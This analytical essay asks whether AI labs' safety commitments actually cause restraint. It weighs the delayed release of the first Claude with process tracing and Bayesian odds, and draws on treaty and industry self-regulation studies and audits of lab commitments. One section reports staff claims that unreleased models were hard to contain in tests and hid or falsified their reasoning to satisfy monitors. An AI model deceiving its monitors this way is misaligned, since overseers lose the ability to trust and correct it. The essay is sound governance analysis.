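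Anthropic moved engineers away from the product, which a lab with an unfinished or broken model would be unlikely to do. The faults were in how Anthropic and its partners ran their tests, and customers couldn't see them. But none of the thresholds in the RSP clearly covered a badly isolated test, and Anthropic made its disclosures after OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face breach. The episode looks like a sincere response to an alarming discovery, encouraged partly by the prospect of bad publicity, rather than compliance with a written rule.

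The delayed training run in Anthropic's October filing is harder to assess. The filing is good evidence that a delay occurred, but a run can start late because chips, data or software aren't ready, and a company can use the wait to improve its security. In November a spokesperson mentioned delays to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model, and said they were meant to allow for more security. If that is the delay in the filing, customers wouldn't have noticed the problem given as the reason, which favours safety over readiness as the explanation. A dated schedule showing that the chips stood idle would be much better evidence. OpenAI's September halt is easier to assess because a known incident started it and an outsider can compare the timing.

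### What staff told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some of the models were hard to contain in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning, or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

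According to these sources, staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. Neither company had decided to do either. OpenAI said only that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for limits on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Exame notes that this was a proposal, not a commitment to stop.

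The report rests on anonymous sources, but it is relevant to readiness. If the unreleased models are as capable as the sources say, the labs aren't holding them back because they are too weak to sell. They may be holding them back because nobody can control them. A model that nobody can control is both dangerous and a poor product, so the report doesn't settle whether the delay is a safety decision. Several of the sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which suggests that staff thought the two sometimes conflicted.

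Keeping a powerful model in-house would also be an ambiguous kind of restraint. The company would give up sales, but its own researchers could use the model to build the next one while competitors could not copy it. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". If either company reserves its best model for itself, it would help to know whether it also limits its own use of the model, and whether a rule written beforehand required it to.

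## Weighing all the evidence on one case

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it in-house for research until March 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted to talk to a chatbot. Anthropic later described the delay as a choice, and admirers have treated it as a lab giving up a lead for safety. The public evidence is thin and mixed, as it is for most of these episodes, so the case is useful for learning how to combine several clues when none of them settles the matter.

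### Tests that an explanation can pass or fail

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to explain single events, such as why a government did not go to war. The investigator works out what traces each explanation should have left, then looks for them. Stephen Van Evera sorted such clues into four tests in 1997. In *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), Collier arranged the tests in a table by whether an explanation has to pass each one to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

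An explanation must pass a hoop test to stay in contention, but passing doesn't prove it. Collier teaches the method with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse vanishes on the night that someone drugs a stable boy with opium hidden in curried mutton. The prime suspect is Fitzroy Simpson, who had been lurking around the stable. The poisoner needed the curry to hide the taste of the opium, but a stranger like Simpson could not have chosen what the household ate that night, so he fails the test. Anyone who could influence the menu passes, but that might be several people.

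In a smoking-gun test, passing nearly proves the explanation, while failing weakens it only slightly. If the police find a man standing over the body with a smoking pistol, they can be fairly sure he fired it. But most murderers aren't caught that way, so a suspect who wasn't found like that could still be guilty.

Collier's other two tests are the straw-in-the-wind test, which slightly strengthens or weakens an explanation, and the doubly decisive test, which relies on rare evidence that confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest.

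For the rule about outside testing to have caused the delay of T4 at Tern, the invented lab, it must have existed before the managers delayed the model. This is a hoop test. The email in which the head of sales begs for an exemption while the servers stand idle is close to a smoking gun.

The four tests can be restated as likelihood ratios. Andrew Bennett notes in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* that they draw informally on Bayesian logic, the mathematics of revising a probability as evidence comes in. The figures in this table are invented to show the pattern.

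| Test | Chance of the clue if the commitment was decisive | Chance if it was not | Ratio if the clue turns up | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 15 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 48 | 0.05 |

The last column compares how often a clue is missing under each explanation. If a clue turns up 95% of the time under one explanation and 60% under the other, it is missing 5% and 40% of the time, and 5 divided by 40 is about 0.13. Failing this hoop test therefore cuts the odds of the first explanation to an eighth of what they were, while passing it raises them by about half.

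Real clues fall somewhere between these types. Collier warned against taking the categories rigidly, and in a 2019 addendum he recommended later work that treats them as points on a continuous scale.

### Odds in, odds out

To combine the clues, we need two hypotheses that can't both be true. For Claude they are:

- **Decisive:** without the commitment, Anthropic would have released Claude before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022.
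- **Not decisive:** Anthropic would have held Claude back past that date anyway.

Odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other. The prior odds are those we would give before looking at the evidence on this case, and the posterior odds are those we hold afterwards:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 …

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. Odds of 3 mean 3 ÷ 4, or 75%.

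Motives can coexist, so the hypotheses are worded as the same-decision question from Doyle's case. According to Collier's addendum, Sherry Zaks showed that rival explanations in process tracing are often compatible. Anthropic could have had a sincere principle and too few engineers to launch a product. If either alone would have kept Claude off the market, the episode belongs under "not decisive".

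### Was there anything to keep?

One of Collier's examples is Nina Tannenwald's study of why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Tannenwald argued that horror at the bombing of Japan produced a taboo that later restrained American leaders. Before she could weigh the taboo against other explanations, she had to show that the horror was real and widespread, and that it amounted to a taboo. Similarly, an analyst here must first show that Anthropic had a commitment in 2022.

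Anthropic doesn't seem to have had a published commitment before it released Claude. In *Core views on AI safety*, dated 8 March 2023, the company says it plans "in the near future" to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it can meet safety standards. It would not have described these commitments as a plan if it had already made them. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy followed in September, six months after Claude's release. The promised commitments were about developing models, so even if Anthropic had made them earlier, they might not have covered whether to sell a model it had already built.

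The claim that a published commitment caused this delay therefore fails its hoop test, and no amount of other evidence can rescue it.

It is still plausible that, as a weaker claim, Anthropic's leaders had an informal policy of not being the first to release more capable models and described it in private. Two people have said that Amodei told them something like this. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, came away believing that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier, meaning the best abilities available in any AI system. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who spoke with Amodei in late October 2022, recalled hearing that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones, waiting for somebody else to go first. Nishad Singh, a former executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which was also an early investor, reportedly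 had the same impression.

These accounts became the subject of a public dispute after Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and presented it as better than its competitors' models. Critics said Anthropic had broken its word. Some employees replied that there had never been an explicit commitment, only what one called the company's de facto priorities at the time.

Anthropic's defenders pointed out that a current intention, a commitment that extreme events might override and a solemn vow are different things, and that listeners who badly wanted one lab to behave responsibly may have heard a vow in a statement of intention. The closest thing to a vow in print is in the March 2023 post, where Anthropic explained that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This statement expresses a wish rather than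 a vow, and it is about publishing research.

The critics' best reply is that too many people made the same mistake. They had spoken to Amodei or other staff at different times, and their misunderstanding always helped Anthropic recruit and raise money. If the policy had been real and then changed, Anthropic could have announced the change. Even an honest misunderstanding would be serious when the people misled were investors who cared about the policy.

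The dispute is mostly about 2024, but both sides' accounts are also useful for 2022. Employees who denied that there was a promise conceded that not pushing the frontier had been a priority, which can be enough to hold a model back. Gwern's conversation took place a month before ChatGPT came out, so if he remembers it correctly, Amodei didn't invent the policy to explain why OpenAI released first. But Gwern wrote his account more than a year later, when he already knew the order in which the models had come out.

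The terms of this informal policy are hard to pin down. Anthropic wrote that it had begun to release Claude because the gap between the model and the best publicly available AI had narrowed. Taken literally, this means Claude was still ahead of anything the public could use, so a rule of releasing only second-best models would have forbidden its release. A commenter in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the post, noticed this at the time. An employee had recently told the commenter that Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. The commenter suggested that Claude might have been ahead of public models but not private ones. This is plausible, since GPT-4 came out that same month. It also shows how much freedom people have in applying an unwritten rule.

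From here on, "the commitment" means this informal policy. We can't use the calculation to find out whether a published commitment held Claude back, because that question already has an answer.

### Three clues and their weights

All the figures below are illustrative judgements. Somebody who knows the case better might choose others.

The estimate starts from prior odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of about 33%, that the commitment was decisive. Labs often delay models for ordinary reasons, and in most of the episodes examined so far, the lab would probably have held back even without its commitment. But Anthropic's founders set up the company to do safety research, so the odds shouldn't be very low.

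Anthropic wrote in its March 2023 post that it "decided to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". If a company would write something like this 90% of the time when the policy was decisive, and 60% of the time when it held back for other reasons, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of the policy.

That is slightly more than the 1.2 suggested earlier for announcements in general, because the post describes a particular decision about a particular model, and dozens of employees would have known if it was false. But Anthropic wrote the post most of a year after training the model and in the same month as the launch, when the company had come second and had a strong incentive to say it could have been first.

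**First place in the market.** Anthropic had a working assistant at least five months before ChatGPT appeared, and let OpenAI have the attention, the users and the investors. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* praised the delay on these grounds, saying it showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to provoke elsewhere. Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman reportedly tried to have her removed over the praise. That is good evidence that she was sincere, but she may have known no more about Anthropic's deliberations than other outsiders did.

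The delay was probably not a costly signal by CSET's own definition, which requires a penalty for backing down. In 2022 Anthropic had made no public promise to back down from, and few outsiders knew it had a model to withhold. For our purposes, the cost of the delay is what matters, because a company with a product worth selling usually sells it.

A sellable model is more likely if only the policy stood in the way than if the model was unfinished. Rough estimates of 80% and 40% give a ratio of 2. ChatGPT's later commercial value doesn't justify a much higher ratio, because managers can only give up what they expect to gain. In mid-2022, few people expected a chatbot to become one of the most popular products in the world, and Google had two that it hadn't released.

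**A small firm.** Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic raised $580 million in April 2022, it described itself as a team of around 40 people in San Francisco and said it would spend the money on infrastructure for studying larger models. Serving a chatbot to the public takes chips, engineers to keep it running, and people to deal with customers and abuse. A company of that size may have lacked all of these.

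But there seems to be no direct evidence of a shortage. The argument rests on the size of the team and on how Anthropic said it would spend the money. Anthropic also had money, having raised $124 million the year before. Its early partners at launch included Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, which already had products and users, so Anthropic needed fewer of its own. It might have found such partners in the summer of 2022, although they would have been less eager before ChatGPT. Suppose we would find a firm this small and unprepared 60% of the time if the policy was decisive and 75% of the time if it was not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8, which is mild evidence against the commitment having been decisive.

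The table multiplies these in order.

| Step | Ratio | Odds so far | Probability that the commitment was decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | 0.5 | 33% |
| Company's statement | 1.5 | 0.75 | 43% |
| First place given up | 2 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Small, under-resourced firm | 0.8 | 1.2 | 55% |

The result is about 55%, slightly better than a coin toss.

### Clues that cancel out

Two other facts look important but hardly move the odds.

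In April 2023, a month after Claude's release, TechCrunch obtained an Anthropic pitch deck. According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, the company wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years, enter more than a dozen industries, and spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Anthropic also argued in the deck that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone else to catch up.

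Sceptics can read the deck as proof that Anthropic never minded racing. It does conflict with a policy of releasing only second-best models, though a company could in principle build the best model and keep it in the laboratory. But the deck can also support the opposite conclusion about 2022, because if Anthropic was this ambitious, it would have wanted to sell Claude as soon as it could, and something must have stopped it. The deck also dates from after ChatGPT, which changed what every AI company could hope to earn, so it is a poor guide to what Anthropic's managers wanted a year earlier. A ratio of about 1 seems fair, which leaves the odds unchanged.

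The timing of the release is equally ambiguous. Anthropic released Claude soon after a competitor had gone first, as we would expect from its informal policy. But Google opened Bard to the public in the same month, and the best explanation for that was that ChatGPT had given Google more to lose by waiting and made mistakes less embarrassing. ChatGPT's release removed the reason for Anthropic's policy and raised the commercial pressure on Anthropic on the same day, so the end of the delay can't show which of them mattered.

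The three months or so between ChatGPT and Claude are slightly stronger evidence. If the policy had been the only thing delaying a finished product, Anthropic could have launched before Christmas. It evidently still had work to do on the model, the servers or the contracts with partners. Someone who gives this a likelihood ratio of 0.7 would end with odds of 0.84, or about 46%. The objection is that Anthropic had no reason to prepare a launch while its policy ruled one out, so the policy itself could have caused some of the unreadiness in December.

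People have also argued about whether the delay did any good. One theory is that OpenAI's staff heard about Claude or saw a demonstration and rushed ChatGPT out in response, which would mean that withholding Claude didn't prevent a race. The person who proposed this theory gave it only about a 30% chance. Whether it is true doesn't affect the odds that a policy caused the delay, because a policy can hold a model back without achieving its purpose.

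### How much depends on each number

A calculation like this is most useful for finding which judgements affect the result most. The simplest check is to remove one clue and multiply again.

If we drop the company's statement because it is self-serving, the odds become 0.5 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8, or about 44%. We gave that one blog post only modest weight, but it was enough to move the estimate from below 50% to above it. The difference between 55% and 44% is too small to rely on, and anyone who says that the commitment "probably" caused the delay is depending on Anthropic's own statement.

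Changing the prior matters more.

| Prior odds | Probability with the company's statement | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (20%) | 38% | 29% |
| 1 to 2 (33%) | 55% | 44% |
| 1 to 1 (50%) | 71% | 62% |

The three clues together multiply the odds by 2.4, so anyone who starts above roughly 29% will end above 50%. Without the statement, the starting point has to be above 38%. Our prior of 33% lies between the two, so removing the statement moves our estimate from above 50% to below it.

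The weight given to first place matters about as much as the prior. If Anthropic's managers expected little from a chatbot in 2022, the ratio might be 1.2 instead of 2, which would lower the probability to 42%. If they had a forecast that Claude would make the company famous, the ratio might be 4, which would raise the probability to 71%.

The clues also overlap. If Anthropic had no means of launching Claude in 2022, it gave up nothing by letting OpenAI go first. Strictly, each ratio should be calculated assuming that the clues already counted are true, so someone convinced by the staffing argument should lower the ratio of 2 towards 1 as well as applying the 0.8. Lowering it all the way to 1 leaves odds of 0.6, or a probability of about 38%.

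### Three reports, one source

Multiplying ratios is only valid when each clue adds new information. If someone gave the March 2023 post, the praise in *Decoding Intentions* and a magazine profile that calls the delay principled a ratio of 1.5 each, the odds would be 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 2 × 0.8 = 2.7, or a probability of 73%. But if the researchers and the magazine both learned the reason for the delay from Anthropic, all three documents repeat the company's own account and should share a single ratio of 1.5.

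Sceptics can make the same mistake with the pitch deck. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) and the Slashdot item both summarise TechCrunch's article, and all three rest on the same slides, so their agreement adds no further evidence.

Whether two sources are independent can depend on the question. Moskovitz and Gwern each heard from Amodei directly. Two listeners are better evidence than one that he described such a policy, because they are less likely to have misheard him in the same way. They are no better than one as evidence that the policy governed what Anthropic did, since both depend on Amodei having described it truthfully. The informal policy also passed the hoop test because of their accounts, so adding another ratio for them would count them twice.

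A quick way to check whether two documents are independent evidence is to ask whether one would still hold up if the other were false. If Anthropic had misdescribed its reasons in March 2023, much of the later praise would have to be discarded too, but the report of a 40-person team would be unaffected.

### Objections to putting numbers on it

The most common complaint, that the precision is false, is right as far as it goes. Nobody has counted how often labs in Anthropic's position write such posts, so the 90% and 60% behind the ratio of 1.5 are guesses, and multiplying guesses produces a figure that looks like a measurement. "55%" should never appear in an argument without its inputs, and a range shows the uncertainty better. With the priors and ratios tried above, the answer runs from 29% to 71%, or "about as likely as not". But someone who weighs the same evidence in prose is guessing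 at the same quantities without writing them down. "Anthropic could have been first and chose not to be, which speaks well of it" also relies on a prior and a ratio, without stating either.

A more serious objection is that the prior decides the result. Three weak clues can't shift anybody far, so people who trusted Anthropic at the start will still trust it, and people who didn't will remain unconvinced. The objection is largely correct for this case, so the first Claude can't do much to settle whether Anthropic keeps its principles, although both sides cite it. The prior matters less when the evidence is stronger. Two people who start at 20% and 50% are still 30 points apart after a combined likelihood ratio of 4, but only 9 points apart after a combined ratio of 30.

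Someone who has already decided that the delay was principled can also adjust the ratios until their product supports that conclusion. Collier makes a related complaint that scholars writing up their research may overstate how well their findings fit what was already known. It helps to write down every ratio before multiplying any of them, and to have someone on the opposite side set the ratios independently so that the two lists can be compared.

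That comparison is the main reason to do the exercise. Two people can argue about whether "Anthropic held Claude back on principle" without finding out why they disagree. If they fill in the table, they may discover that they agree about the company's statement and the small team, and disagree only about whether anyone in 2022 expected a chatbot to be worth much. A document showing Anthropic's forecasts could answer that question.

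The table also shows how much such a document would change the probability. Suppose a memo from August 2022 showed a manager reporting that the servers and a first customer were ready, and Amodei replying that launching would speed up the race. With a smoking-gun ratio of 15, the odds would rise from 1.2 to 18, or about 95%. A capacity plan from the same month showing that Anthropic could not have served more than a few hundred users might have a ratio of one fifteenth, which would lower the probability to about 7%. No such memo or plan has been published, though Anthropic could release its 2022 launch plans if it wanted credit for restraint.

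## Correcting for which episodes are remembered

Outsiders know that Anthropic held back the first Claude mainly because Anthropic told them, in the month it had a product to launch. If the company had sold Claude in August 2022, nobody would cite the episode in arguments about whether labs keep their promises. The examples people use in those arguments are therefore not a fair sample. Studying the famous cases more carefully doesn't correct for this, because the cases that would change the overall picture are unknown.

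### How episodes get lost or relabelled

Labs are the first to select which episodes become public. A company that holds a model back for safety can announce it and expect some admiration, while a company that cuts a test short has no reason to mention it. The public can therefore get a flattering picture of labs even if no company lies.

Journalists then choose among the stories that reach them. They still retell the GPT-2 story because readers are interested when a lab calls its own program dangerous. A lab that runs its tests on schedule and releases the model gives them nothing to write about. Most failures are also dull, because a lab that breaks its testing rule usually faces no consequences if the model turns out to be harmless.

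Some restraint leaves hardly any trace, as when a lab never starts a training run or a salesperson turns a customer away by phone. A rule can work so well that nobody has to make a decision. If everyone in Tern's sales department knows that the company won't sell to weapons makers, nobody brings such a deal to the managers, so there is no refusal to remember.

Hindsight changes how people describe the episodes they remember. OpenAI's staff, for example, came to describe GPT-2's release as a staged release from the beginning. A delay also looks wise and principled if the technology later proves dangerous, but like a stunt if it proves harmless, whatever the managers believed at the time.

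These filters don't always favour the labs. A lab that withholds a model may keep quiet about it because an announcement would show competitors what is possible or worry investors. The public learned only through a leak that OpenAI was holding back a finished watermark for ChatGPT. A lab with more principled reasons could be just as silent, and would then get no credit for its restraint.

### A hundred decisions

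Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's commitment calls for restraint on 100 occasions. The commitment makes the lab hold back on 10 of them. The lab holds back on another 30 for other reasons, such as a faulty product or a shortage of chips, and would have done so without the commitment. It goes ahead on the remaining 60 despite the commitment.

The lab publicises half of the cases where it holds back, and calls them principled whatever the real reason. The public remembers a tenth of its failures to hold back. A historian who later collects the known cases will find 20 supposedly principled acts and 6 failures, and conclude that the lab held back 77% of the time. It actually held back 40% of the time, and the commitment was decisive only 10% of the time.

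If the lab publicises both kinds of restraint equally, the commitment caused 5 of the 20 principled acts. The historian might discover this by studying the documents and costs in each case, but would still think restraint much more common than it was, because studying those 20 cases doesn't reveal the 54 forgotten failures.

The distortion follows a simple rule:

apparent odds of restraint = true odds × (share of restraint publicised ÷ share of failures remembered)

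The true odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. The chances of being remembered are a half and a tenth, a ratio of 5. Multiplying the true odds by 5 gives apparent odds of 3.33, or a rate of 77%. Anyone who knew the ratio could divide the apparent odds by it to recover the true rate. Nobody knows the ratio for AI labs, but the table shows how much it changes the apparent rate when the true rate is 40%.

| Restraint publicised | Failures remembered | Known principled acts | Known failures | Apparent rate of restraint |
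|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20 | 6 | 77% |
| 20% | 10% | 8 | 6 | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 10% | 50% | 4 | 30 | 12% |

The last row could describe a secretive lab whose former employees talk to reporters. It would look much worse than it is.

The mix of motives among the known cases is just as uncertain. The 20 publicised acts would include all 10 commitment-driven ones if the lab announced them all, but only 2 if it treated following its rules as routine and rarely announced it. The second possibility is realistic because restraint that no rule required, such as Anthropic's with Mythos Preview, can be more newsworthy.

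This affects the prior in a calculation like the one for the first Claude, which began at 33%. Someone who believed the first version of the model would begin at 25%, the commitment-driven share of publicised acts. They should then leave out the 1.5 ratio for Anthropic's statement, because every case in that 25% came with a similar statement. Applying the other two ratios gives about 35%, compared with the earlier 55%.

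### Easy promises

Researchers who study treaties have argued over a similar problem since the 1990s. Several found that governments generally comply with treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations, and some concluded that punishment matters little. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that governments choose which treaties to sign, and that most treaties require only small departures from what governments would have done anyway.

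They illustrate this with a story about school orchestras. A member of a school board wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost 75% of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds about the same small number in both, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces, she can't tell from the number of mistakes what the cuts did.

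Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it. Since nobody can observe that directly, they suggest estimating it from conduct when the treaty was signed, or from the trend before that. They also show why deep agreements are harder to keep. In their model of two countries that each start with 100% tariffs, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each country would punish cheating by raising its tariffs for two periods. Even with the threat of permanent retaliation, cuts deeper than about 37% fail because the countries gain more by cheating.

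Labs write most of their own commitments, so they have even more freedom to choose easy ones than governments negotiating with each other. A promise to publish a model's abilities requires almost no change in behavior, because a lab that wants customers will advertise those abilities anyway. Anthropic's original promise to pause was demanding, and the company dropped it in the 2026 rewrite of the RSP before it had to pause. A high rate of compliance with the remaining promises would therefore be weak evidence of how labs treat demanding ones.

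### Willing signatories

A promise can also attract those who already intended to behave as it requires. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested this on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which a country promises not to restrict its residents' foreign payments for things like imports. Her data cover up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, and non-signatories in 76%.

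Much of the change came before countries signed, so the gap makes the promise look more powerful than it was. About four years before signing, the share of countries with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. Countries that were about to sign behaved much like those that already had. This is partly because the IMF first pressed countries to lift their restrictions and then encouraged them to sign.

Von Stein's statistical model allows for influences that nobody can measure, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She found that these influences accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect a standard analysis attributes to the promise. In a country's first year without restrictions, having signed still made it 13% less likely to bring them back. From the second year on, signing had almost no effect of its own.

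*The Constraining Power of International Treaties (2005)* disputes von Stein's conclusion. It accepts that willing countries sign more often, but argues that a treaty can both select countries and constrain them. It also criticises the strong assumptions behind her statistical method. Both sides agree that comparing those who promised with those who didn't is not enough to show that the promise changed their behaviour.

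Von Stein's approach suggests looking at how AI labs behaved before they made a promise. The inclination to hold back both GPT-2 and the first Claude seems to have come before the published rule. The rule could still have bound the companies later, when they wanted something else, so the years after a change of leadership or the arrival of a new competitor are the most informative.

Even if only those already willing to comply make a promise, it can still help outsiders identify them. Von Stein thinks Article VIII worked this way, since a country had to make the difficult changes before it could sign. Nobody checks an AI lab's conduct before it publishes a charter, so a charter is weaker evidence that the lab was already willing to comply.

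### Who joined Responsible Care

The chemical industry's experience shows what can happen when nobody checks. American chemical companies created Responsible Care in 1989, when public opinion of them was falling after a series of disasters, including the gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India. Members of the industry's main trade association had to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for pollution. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress, and in the programme's first years the association expelled nobody for falling short.

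In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members among about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They used a government register of toxic emissions, weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, and estimated how much pollution to expect from a factory of a given size and type.

Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. King and Lenox found no evidence that members cleaned up faster than non-members. In their simpler comparisons members improved more slowly, but this difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. They therefore warn against claiming that the programme made members worse. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they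 were.

Over the same period, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Managers at a member firm whose emissions were falling could have sincerely credited Responsible Care. Only the comparison with firms that had made no such commitment shows why that explanation was doubtful.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. The finding therefore applies to a promise without outside checks or penalties. King and Lenox contrast the programme with the American nuclear industry's self-regulation, which seems to have worked better with a government regulator in the background.

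King and Lenox could make their comparison because American law required factories above a certain size to report toxic emissions, whether or not their owners had joined a voluntary program. They point out that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is one of them, since there is no register of the tests that labs skipped or the models they withheld.

### Starting from the commitments

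To avoid relying on remembered episodes, an auditor should first write down every commitment the lab has made, with its dates and exact wording. The auditor should then list every occasion on which each commitment applied, and only after that look up what the lab did. The order matters because someone who starts from known acts of restraint will find a commitment to match nearly all of them.

The occasions have to come from a source that doesn't depend on how well the lab behaved. The table lists possible sources for four commitments.

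| Commitment | What counts as an occasion | Where to find occasions | What would probably stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule that models at its High threshold need safeguards | Each model that reaches the threshold | System cards and release dates | Models that OpenAI used only internally |
| Google's pledge against weapons work, from 2018 to February 2025 | Each weapons project it could have joined | Public tenders and contract awards | Private approaches that it declined |
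| Anthropic's usage policy | Each request for a prohibited use | Court filings and press reports | Nearly all ordinary refusals |
| OpenAI's forecast that safety would reduce its publishing | Each new model or major result | Papers and product launches | Results that it never mentioned |

The auditor should include commitments that the lab later weakened or dropped. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for a safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. An audit that used only current commitments would leave out the promises that the companies found hardest to keep, making their record look better than it is. The auditor should also list each change and note how close the old rule was to applying.

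An auditor should record unknown outcomes in a separate column. Suppose Tern has released twelve models since it promised thirty days of outside testing. An auditor confirms the full thirty days for five of them and shorter tests for four, but finds no information about the other three. Tern kept its promise between 42% and 67% of the time, depending on what happened with those three. If newspapers had covered only T4, which got its thirty days, the public would think that Tern always kept its promise.

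Even a complete list would miss the deals that nobody proposed because everyone knew the rule, though interviews with sales staff might turn up a few. The list also wouldn't show whether the promise caused the five full tests, which might have happened without it. The auditor would still need evidence from documents, costs and comparisons, but would apply it to all twelve releases, or a random selection of them, instead of only the famous one.

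### What audits of AI companies have found

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models can do. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments.

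They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 480 combinations of company and question, they looked for evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every combination separately and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. They blamed many of the disagreements on vague wording, since it is hard to say what would count as failing to "advance privacy".

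The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence of compliance, so it does not prove that a company broke its word. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a firm may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may have complied without showing it. Because the researchers excluded leaks and press reports, journalists' preference for striking stories does not affect their audit, but companies still control what outsiders learn.

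High scores can also be misleading. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking audio and images as made by AI, partly because companies that make no such products passed automatically. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which the researchers attributed to market forces. In both cases the companies did what they had promised, but the promise probably changed very little.

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. The later group had slightly less time to publish evidence, but the researchers think the gap is more likely to exist because the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, this matches von Stein's finding that the governments quickest to make commitments are those with the least to change.

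The most recent of the regular scorecards is the summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank concerned with extreme risks from AI. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public data and information that the companies supplied. They used American school grades, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

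No company scored above C+. The table compares the index grades with the White House scores for the four companies that appear in both. The index grades Google DeepMind rather than Google as a whole.

| Company | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Index overall, July 2026 | Index: safety frameworks | Index: existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
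| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google | 77% | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's grade had fallen from C+ since the winter edition, while Anthropic's had not changed.

Wang and colleagues asked whether companies could show that they had done what they promised, while the index covers much more, including current harms and preparations for AI as capable as people. A company that promised little and kept its word could still get a failing grade on the index. The grades also depend partly on whether companies cooperate, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores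 don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

Neither exercise can show that a commitment caused anything, because the marks in both would be the same under different explanations. We would expect Anthropic's first place in the index if its policies restrain it, but also if cautious people founded the company and wrote down what they meant to do, or if its customers pay for a reputation for safety.

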